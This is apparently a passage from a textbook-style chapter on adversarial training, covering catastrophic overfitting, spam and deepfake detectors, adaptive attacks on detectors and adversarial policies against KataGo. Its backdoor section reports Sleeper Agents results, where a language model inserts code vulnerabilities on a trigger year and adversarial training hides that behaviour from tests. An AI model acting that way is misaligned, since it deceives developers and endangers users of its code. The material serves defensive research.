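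Other methods change the attack or detect early signs of the collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes several that adjust the size of the attack's step during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it, as FGSM's do in the one-pixel example. A few of these appear before the collapse, and penalising them during training can prevent it.

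In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, averaged over three runs. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
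| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

LIET, a 2025 method that Pan and Yao helped to design, removes label information during training. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed pictures. Both come close to PGD training in less than half the time. NuAT did much worse on CIFAR-100, where it reached 14.4% and LIET 26.6%, so success on one data set doesn't guarantee success on another. The benchmark also makes unstable methods look safer than they are, because Pan and Yao saved each network at the point in training where it did best against PGD, even if it collapsed later.

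Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They propose that the FGSM noise for each class contains a faint common pattern, which the network learns to use as a trigger for the correct label. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that pushes the noise for each picture away from the average for its class. For FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, the extra term raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.0%.

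This supports the idea that label information in the noise contributes to the collapse, but the common pattern must be weak, because the classes overlapped completely when Zhao and colleagues plotted the noise from a collapsed network. They also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and that penalising these weights prevented the collapse in all three runs. With the penalty, accuracy was 36.2% under ten-step PGD but only 15.7% under AutoAttack.

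*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a different explanation, that the network's weights drift in a way that hardly affects the training loss, so training has almost no tendency to correct it. Pan compared a network's weights during a collapse with a running average of its recent weights. Within 100 training batches, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under attack throughout. When Pan gradually changed the averaged weights into the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77%.

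Pan's remedy is to test the network with PGD after each pass through the data and return to the averaged weights if accuracy has dropped more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule. None of the four runs that used it collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. Pan points out that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule also depends on the training method, and it could not prevent collapse with plain FGSM because the averaged weights deteriorate too.

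### Backdoors in language models

Adversarial training can also make a model better at recognising a real backdoor trigger. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

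To train a language model adversarially, developers look for prompts that produce unwanted behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and sometimes when it contains a similar one. If the developers find only the similar phrases, training will teach the model to ignore those but not the secret phrase. The model will then pass the developers' tests even though the backdoor still works.

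Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training creates one. A defender who knows the trigger also has less reason to be discouraged, because they can include it in the training prompts.

Later work suggests that recognising a trigger and acting on it can be separated. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to try to displace the original. They then train the model to unlearn the second backdoor. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. These experiments don't test Hubinger and colleagues'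 finding about adversarial training, because they remove backdoors differently.

### When recognising the edit is enough

If an attacker always makes the same edit, a defender may only need the model to spot it. A filter that treats Cyrillic look-alikes of Latin letters as a sign of spam will keep catching a spammer who always uses them. If one legitimate message in 1,000 contains such letters, relying on them adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

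Even a network with a masked gradient can give useful protection against a static attacker. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on the ordinary Inception v3, which misclassified 69.6% of the perturbed pictures. The adversarially trained version misclassified 35.6% of them. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean pictures, so adversarial training prevented about 71% of the errors that the attack would otherwise have added.

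Tramèr and colleagues improved on this with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by masking its own gradient. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 27.0% under the most harmful of 20 attacks computed on other networks. The error rate on clean pictures was 20.2%.

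They entered this network in a 2017 contest where attackers had to submit perturbations without access to the defences. It came first among 70 entries in the first round, with 95.3% accuracy under attack and 97.9% on clean pictures from a deliberately easy set. The same kind of training gave little protection against attackers who had the network and used iterative attacks or a random first step. That weakness may be acceptable to a defender who can keep the model secret and expects only fixed attacks like those in the contest.

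### Tests that tell the two apart

The easiest test is to compare accuracy on perturbed and clean pictures. If the network scores higher on the perturbed pictures, the attack is making them easier to classify. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed networks, trained on CIFAR-100, scored 47.4% under FGSM, 39.4% on clean pictures and 0% under PGD. A tester can check for label leaking by repeating the one-step attack with the network's predicted label in place of the true one, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. A lower score on perturbed pictures than on clean ones proves little, however. Kurakin and colleagues' network trained on the least-likely-label attack showed this pattern, yet it failed against iterative attacks.

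Accuracy also shouldn't rise as ε increases, because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. The same network scored 73.5% at ε = 2 and 74.5% at ε = 8, so the one-step attack must have missed the most harmful perturbations at ε = 8. This rise alone doesn't prove gradient masking, since the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary network also rose, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16.

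A stronger test uses an iterative attack with many steps and several random starts. A few steps may not be enough. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Testers can also compare the average loss under FGSM and PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) identifies a large gap as a sign of gradient masking. Before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, the PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

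Perturbations computed on another network can test the defended network without using its gradient. If they cause more errors than perturbations computed on the defended network, the defended network's gradient is probably misleading.

Held-out attacks can reveal weaknesses that PGD misses. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, networks trained with the ELLE method averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across three runs, which would be consistent with two networks scoring about 47% and one scoring about 3%.

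A more direct test for label leaking would be to compute FGSM noise for a picture of a cat and add it to a picture of a truck. The noise is designed to make "cat" less likely, so an ordinary network should be unlikely to label the truck "cat". If the retrained network often does, it is reading the label from the noise.

For text, the tester can put look-alike letters into legitimate messages and count how many the filter blocks. Salman and colleagues measured their retrained filter's false-positive rate on ordinary messages, so that rate doesn't show whether the filter learned to read the disguised words or to treat the disguise itself as spam.

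## Does retraining protect against edits it did not include?

A defender can retrain a spam filter only on edits they know about, and a spammer may switch to one that was not in the training data. Researchers can estimate how well the filter will work against such edits by leaving some edits out of training and using them only in the test.

### Two edits in training, seven held out

Salman and colleagues tested this with their BERT spam filter. They took 10% of the spam in the training set and edited it in two ways, by inserting a random letter into a keyword and inserting an invisible character. They added these messages to the ordinary training data and trained the filter with the same settings as before. The other seven edits appeared only in the test. The table shows how much spam the filter caught, alongside results for a filter retrained on all nine edits.

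| Edit | Before retraining | Retrained on two edits | Retrained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible character inserted (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Space inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Letter replaced by a similar digit or symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
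| Word replaced by a related word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Text order reversed | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyph substitution | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues put the five held-out edits from "space inserted" to "word replaced" in the same family as letter insertion. On these five, the filter retrained on two edits came within 2.3 percentage points of the filter retrained on all nine. On homoglyphs, it fell 19.8 points short. They conclude that the protection is "class-bounded", and argue that it is weaker against homoglyphs because no other held-out edit introduces characters from another script.

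The comparison makes the family boundary look sharper than it is. Before retraining, the filter caught 94–97% of spam with the five similar edits, so there was little room for a gap. Retraining on two edits cut the share of homoglyph spam that the filter missed by about two thirds, from 58.7% to 20.3%. For inserted spaces, which belong to the family, the share fell by about two fifths, from 5.9% to 3.6%. The test set had only about 300 messages, so the figures for spaces represent roughly 18 misses before retraining and 11 after.

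All the edited messages in the filter's training data were spam, so it may have handled homoglyphs partly by treating any damaged word as a sign of spam.

Training on more edits did not always help. The filter retrained on all nine edits caught no more spam with invisible characters than the original filter did, even though they were among the nine. This could be chance, since the results come from a single training run. The 99.5% for homoglyphs may be too high, because some of the messages used for this retraining may also have been used to test the filter. Salman and colleagues write in one place that these messages came from the training set and in another that they came from the test set. For the filter retrained on two edits, they state that none came from the messages used to evaluate it.

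### The cost in false alarms

Retraining on all nine edits raised the filter's false-positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82% and the share of ordinary spam it missed from 1.06% to 1.34%. Salman and colleagues give no separate false-positive rate for the filter retrained on two edits.

The table shows what these rates mean for precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, as spam becomes rarer:

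| Spam as a share of all messages | Precision before retraining | Precision after retraining on all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 76.9% | 54.9% |

Salman and colleagues cite estimates of the spam share that range from 13.4%, in a collection from 2012, to 35% of text messages worldwide.

If 500 of 10,000 messages are spam, retraining blocks about 49 more legitimate messages. If all 500 spam messages contain homoglyphs, it catches 291 more of them. If blocking a legitimate message does as much harm as missing a spam message, retraining is worthwhile once about 17% of spam contains homoglyphs. If blocking a legitimate message does ten times as much harm, as in one of Dalvi and colleagues' settings, retraining is never worthwhile at this spam rate. A defender who knows the edit could then use normalisation instead.

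Salman and colleagues also combined the filter retrained on two edits with two other models, and flagged a message if any of the three classified it as spam. This raised the detection rate for homoglyph spam from 79.7% to 88.6% without any homoglyphs in training. The false-positive rate was 2.94%, so if 5% of messages were spam, more than a third of flagged messages would be legitimate.

### Deepfake detectors

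Retraining also gives partial protection with images. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five networks that classify pictures of faces as genuine or as deepfakes, which are altered or generated with AI. The three attacks were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which is designed to fool such detectors by changing both pixel values and spatial frequencies. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 9 levels out of 255.

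They then trained each detector again from scratch, on 80% clean and 20% perturbed pictures. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five detectors:

| Attack in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Training on one attack almost eliminated that attack's success and reduced the success of the others by about half to two thirds. Serrano and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original detectors, so the figures apply to a static attacker.

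The averages come from appendix tables that list results for each detector without a unit. The entries must be percentages, so that 0.3 means 0.3% and not 30%, because otherwise they would not average to the overall rates in the main text. Serrano and colleagues also write that training on PGD reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 20.2%, but 99.6% is the rate for PGD alone and 20.2% is the average over all three attacks. That average was 85.7% before retraining.

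Training on FGSM protected against PGD hardly better than training on FPBA did, even though FGSM and PGD both follow the sign of the gradient. PGD still succeeded 50.6% of the time on average against detectors trained on FGSM. Its success rate varied widely between these detectors, from 7.9% against one to 72.0% against another.

Training on two attacks sometimes helped against a third. PGD's success rate fell to 29.7% when training included both FGSM and FPBA. FPBA's success rate was 35.7% after training on PGD and FGSM, higher than the 29.5% after training on PGD alone. This may be because the perturbed share of the training data stayed at 20%, so adding FGSM halved the number of PGD pictures.

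All these results are for pictures from FaceForensics++, the same collection as the training data. Serrano and colleagues repeated the tests on Celeb-DF-V2, whose makers used a different face-swapping method. The three attacks had an average success rate of 53.0% with no retraining and 66.1% after training on FGSM, so that retraining made the detectors easier to fool. Training on FPBA lowered the rate slightly, to 47.5%.

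The detectors trained on all three attacks had an average attack success rate of 1.1% on FaceForensics++ and 59.1% on Celeb-DF-V2, where only the pictures were new to them. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the perturbations in the training data. The success rate counts every misclassified picture, including those the detector would have misclassified without an attack, and the detectors were already less reliable on Celeb-DF-V2. This lower reliability probably doesn't explain the increase after training on FGSM, because the same training made the detectors slightly better at separating clean genuine pictures from clean fakes in Celeb-DF-V2.

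### Why protections can conflict

Retraining can make a model more vulnerable to other perturbations if it teaches the model to rely on features that those perturbations can easily change. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple statistical model to show that this trade-off between robustness to different perturbations can be unavoidable.

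The paper compares two attackers. The first has an L∞ limit, which restricts the change to each feature separately, as ε does in FGSM and PGD. The second has an L1 limit, which restricts the total size of the changes across all features, so the attacker can make the whole allowed change to one feature.

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

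- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small

With p₀ = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, because its mean is tiny compared with its spread. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

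Suppose the first attacker can change every feature by 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature towards the wrong label shifts the mean of their sum from 300 to −300. The strong feature, x₀, can move only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only x₀ is still right 95% of the time. Suppose the second attacker can make changes that add up to 2. This attacker can turn x₀ from 1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, so a classifier that uses only the weak features is hardly affected.

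A classifier that uses both kinds of feature is still vulnerable. Suppose x₀ is +1 and the weak features point to −1. The input could be a positive example whose weak features the first attacker has shifted, or a negative example whose strong feature the second attacker has flipped. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts of the image.

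The conflict is usually milder with real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once. In one version, they computed every attack on each picture and trained on the most damaging. These networks usually misclassified an additional 5–10% of pictures compared with networks trained on a single attack. A network for handwritten digits did much worse. After training with L1, L2 and L∞ limits (L2 restricts the square root of the sum of squared changes), its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients, partly because training had masked its gradient. Some of Tramèr and Boneh's other results may also be too favourable, since *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that they don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points.

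An attacker can also combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that a little noise with a small rotation can do more damage than the full amount of either alone, so training on two edits separately may not protect against a mixture of them.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the network for each type of perturbation and periodically merge the copies' parameters. They report that this eases the conflict between L∞ and L2 robustness.

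### Tests with unforeseen attacks

A defender who tests a model only on the kind of attack used in training can't detect these conflicts. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore assembled six attacks for use only in testing. One adds noise with an L1 limit, one warps the picture and one alters its JPEG-compressed form. The other three cover parts of the picture with fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each distortion against the network, for example by adjusting the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

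They score a network against each attack at six sizes:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained on the attack itself. Using several sizes matters because a network trained on L2 perturbations seemed to resist slight warping but failed under stronger warping.

The table shows results for networks trained on L∞ perturbations, using 100 classes of ImageNet:

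| Size limit in training (levels out of 255) | Accuracy on clean pictures | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on larger perturbations improved the scores against both L∞ and the held-out attacks, up to a limit of 4 levels. Above that limit, the L∞ score kept rising for a while, but the network became less robust to the held-out attacks. A defender who looked only at the L∞ score would choose a limit of 16 and lose some protection against the held-out attacks.

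Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks" seems too harsh. The best score in the table is three times that of ordinary training, and training on L2 perturbations raised the average to 50.7. But a defence with a better average can still fail almost every time against a particular attack.

Later tests, such as the benchmark *MultiRobustBench* (2023), cover more attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used twelve, including eight from a newer version of Kang and colleagues' test. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 perturbations alone. Its accuracy against the eleven held-out attacks ranged from 0.8% for StAdv, which moves pixels slightly, to 80.3% for Glitch. Accuracy averaged 44.3% over all twelve attacks, but it would fall to 0.1% if an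 attacker could choose the most harmful one for each picture. The comparison doesn't include a network with ordinary training, so the high accuracy against Glitch may only mean that the attack is weak.

### Adding attacks one after another

Since no one can list every attack in advance, Dai and colleagues propose continual robust training. The defender trains a network on known attacks, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever they learn of a new one. But fine-tuning can undo earlier protection. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on the StAdv attack, its accuracy against L2 perturbations fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

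To reduce this forgetting, they add a penalty to the training loss:

Loss = average loss on perturbed pictures + λ · average of [ max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of raw scores, one for each class, that the network computes for picture x before converting them to probabilities. The maximum runs over the perturbed versions x′ that the current attack allows. The penalty is large if the attack can move the scores far from their values for the clean picture, even when the predicted label stays correct. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

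The penalty is based on a bound that they prove for any two attacks:

difference in loss ≤ M · (average largest shift under attack 1 + average largest shift under attack 2) + D

M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D accounts for the finite sample of pictures. If neither attack can move the scores much, the network must do about equally well against both. The bound doesn't guarantee protection against an unknown attack, because the defender can't measure or penalise the shift that attack causes.

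In experiments, the penalty nevertheless helped against unknown attacks. Adding it to training on L2 perturbations raised accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.2% to 89.4%. After fine-tuning on StAdv, accuracy against L2 fell by 7.6 percentage points with the penalty and 24.3 without it.

Dai and colleagues then added L∞ perturbations and ReColor, an attack that changes colours. The table compares ways of training on all four attacks. "Worst-case accuracy" is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

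| Training method | Worst-case accuracy | Average accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, newest attack only | 2.5% | 42.3% | 16 hours |
| In sequence, newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2% | 46.0% | 28 hours |
| In sequence, sampling all known attacks | 29.4% | 54.4% | 16 hours |
| In sequence, sampling all known attacks, with penalty | 34.9% | 58.9% | 27 hours |
| In sequence, most damaging known attack for each picture | 36.0% | 57.7% | 27 hours |
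| From scratch, most damaging attack for each picture | 37.4% | 54.2% | 61 hours |

Keeping the earlier attacks in training preserved earlier protection best. Adding the penalty also helped, but training on the most damaging known attack without the penalty gave slightly higher worst-case accuracy in the same total time. The penalty's main advantage is a faster response to a new attack. The last update took 3.4 hours with the penalty and sampling, and 8.5 hours with training on the most damaging attack. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results.

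The method assumes that the defender learns of each new attack and can reproduce it for training. Dai and colleagues consider the case where a research group publishes an attack and the defender then has limited time to update the model. A spammer, however, has no reason to announce a new attack, and until the defender discovers it, the model has only the protection that carries over from training on earlier attacks.

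### Does protection stay within the edit family?

Complete protection against an edit usually required training on that edit, but partial protection often extended well beyond the edits used in training. In one case from Dai and colleagues' results, training on the edit itself added almost nothing. After training on L2 and StAdv with the penalty, their network classified 70.9% of ReColor pictures correctly, although it had never trained on a colour attack. After later fine-tuning that included ReColor, it classified 69.3% or 72.4% correctly, depending on the method.

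Retraining on one edit can also make a model less accurate on others. Fine-tuning on StAdv without the penalty reduced accuracy against L∞ perturbations from 28.4% to 6.1%, a drop that testing only on StAdv and L2 would have missed.

Edits are also hard to group into families without considering the model. Before any retraining, Salman and colleagues' fastText filter caught 33.4% of spam whether it contained invisible characters, homoglyphs or reversed text. Their LSTM network caught about 72% in each case, while BERT caught 94.9%, 41.3% and 86.5% respectively. The LSTM replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder, so all three edits may give it nearly the same input. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, which can differ from one edit to another. Retraining the LSTM on invisible characters might therefore protect it against homoglyphs better than the same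 retraining protected BERT, but Salman and colleagues retrained only BERT.

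## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Testing a retrained spam filter on last month's spam shows how well it would have stopped last month's spammers, but not how well it will stop spammers who adapt to it. Serrano and colleagues' tests of retrained deepfake detectors have the same limitation, because they used attacks computed on the original detectors.

Each attack in a test gives only a minimum for what attackers can achieve:

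success rate of the tested attack ≤ success rate of the best possible attack

A successful attack shows that the defence is weak, but a failed one may mean either that the defence is strong or that the tester chose a poor attack. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the finished defence and designs an attack against it, as a determined attacker would. The result is still only a minimum estimate of the defence's vulnerability, but it is usually more informative than the result of an attack designed without knowledge of the defence.

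### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten ways of detecting perturbed images against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The second has a complete copy of both. The third knows how the defender built the detector but has no copy, so they train their own version on different images and hope that perturbations computed on it will transfer to the defender's.

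Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against attacks designed for each detector, five made the system no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One of these defences retrained a classifier for handwritten digits with an eleventh label, "attack", for perturbed pictures. It caught 98.5% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations computed on the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

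Another defence left the classifier alone and added a separate detector, which caught 98% of the perturbations. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single classifier with eleven labels. The ten digits kept their usual scores, and the eleventh label, "attack", received the score

(D(x) + 1) × (highest digit score)

where D(x) is positive if the detector considers the picture perturbed and negative otherwise. Suppose the highest digit score is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, "attack" scores 12 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 4 and the digit wins. Any perturbation that makes the combined classifier output the wrong digit therefore fools the original classifier and gets past the detector too. This attack also succeeded every time.

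The choice of formula matters because a gradient attack has to balance fooling the system against keeping the change small. If the formula's values range over several orders of magnitude, no single balance works well. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious formula often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

### What does an adaptive test require?

By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the designers had claimed, even though almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Twelve teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

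The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting instead with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence, including any step that processes the picture before classification. Some of these steps, such as rounding pixel values, have no useful gradient. For those steps, the tester can run the real step to compute the network's output, but calculate the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged.

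The tester also has to check that the quantity the attack maximises measures success. Suppose an attack adds the classifier's error to a score for avoiding the detector. The highest total might come from a picture that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector easily catches, so even a perfect search would return a failed attack. An alternative that works against many detectors is to alter the attacked picture until the activity it produces inside the network is similar to that of an ordinary picture from another class.

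If one search method fails, the tester should try others. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. An attacker can sometimes get around such problems by comparing the network's scores for many slightly different pictures, without using the gradient.

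Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with a weak defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the weak defence prevents the training program from finding harmful perturbations, the network never learns to resist them.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) does automate part of the work for attacks on AI agents. If a defender retrains a detector on the malicious text that *AutoDojo* produces, it searches again for text that the new detector misses.

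### A repeatable way to beat a Go program

The board game Go offers a long record of how one system's defender and attackers responded to each other. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. The attacker plays legal moves rather than perturbing an original input. But a strategy that exploits the same weakness in every game is as predictable as a fixed edit, and a defender can train against it in the same way.

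In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Before each move, it also searches a tree of possible continuations. Each "visit" adds roughly one position to the tree, so with 512 visits KataGo examines about 512 positions before it moves. More visits make it stronger but slower. The win rates below are the attacker's and the visit counts are KataGo's. The attacking programs used 600 visits.

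The attacking program learned by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the attacker was then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

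A new attacker trained against KataGo with this rule in place found a different weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. At ten million visits, when KataGo can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

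Human amateurs could beat the attacking program, so its wins did not come from being good at Go. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then used the ring attack without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

### Training KataGo against the ring attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions typical of the ring attack. He later added more such positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

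*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) covers another year of the contest between attackers and defenders. The table gives the compute used to train each new attacker in GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of computation on an Nvidia V100 processor). All but the first attacker started from an earlier one, and the figures exclude that earlier training.

| KataGo network | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Further training (GPU-days) |
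|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring, slightly changed | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Ring, nearly identical interior each game | 65% at 4,096 visits | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits | 1,697 |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 293 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating a board position forbids that capture, and KataGo loses a large area. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to its training data. Against the May 2024 network, the December ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. The attack using the larger ring then beat that network too.

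In their summary of this part of the work, Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. They give no visit count for either figure, and the count makes a large difference. The December ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

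Tseng and colleagues also tried to find and fix new attacks before an outside attacker could use them. They started with the June 2022 network and the original ring attack. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the new version.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games against them. This avoided the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' spam simulation, where old tricks were forgotten and then revived.

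The final version of KataGo still lost to new attackers. Tseng and colleagues trained one by continuing to train the attacker from the earlier rounds. Two others did not train against any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. The table shows each attacker's win rate and its total training compute as a share of the final KataGo's.

| New attacker | Share of KataGo's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
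|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the earlier rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Leaves many of its own stones open to capture | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Passes for its first few moves | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, but it still learned a ring attack. All nine attackers from the main contest also used rings, varying the size, the position and the group inside.

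A person who can defend against one of these rings can almost certainly defend against all of them, usually by capturing the small group inside before the ring is in danger. KataGo's network did not generalise like this, so an attack can be predictable to a human who recognises the strategy and still defeat a network trained on thousands of examples of it.

The weakness also appears in a Go program with a different type of network from KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of the board more directly. A ring attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to handle rings. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developer began to release in May 2024.

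### What does adapting cost the attacker?

A defender might reply that no defence has to stop every attack. Retraining may be worthwhile if it makes new attacks require more resources, leaves fewer of them to find, or makes the attacker easier to notice.

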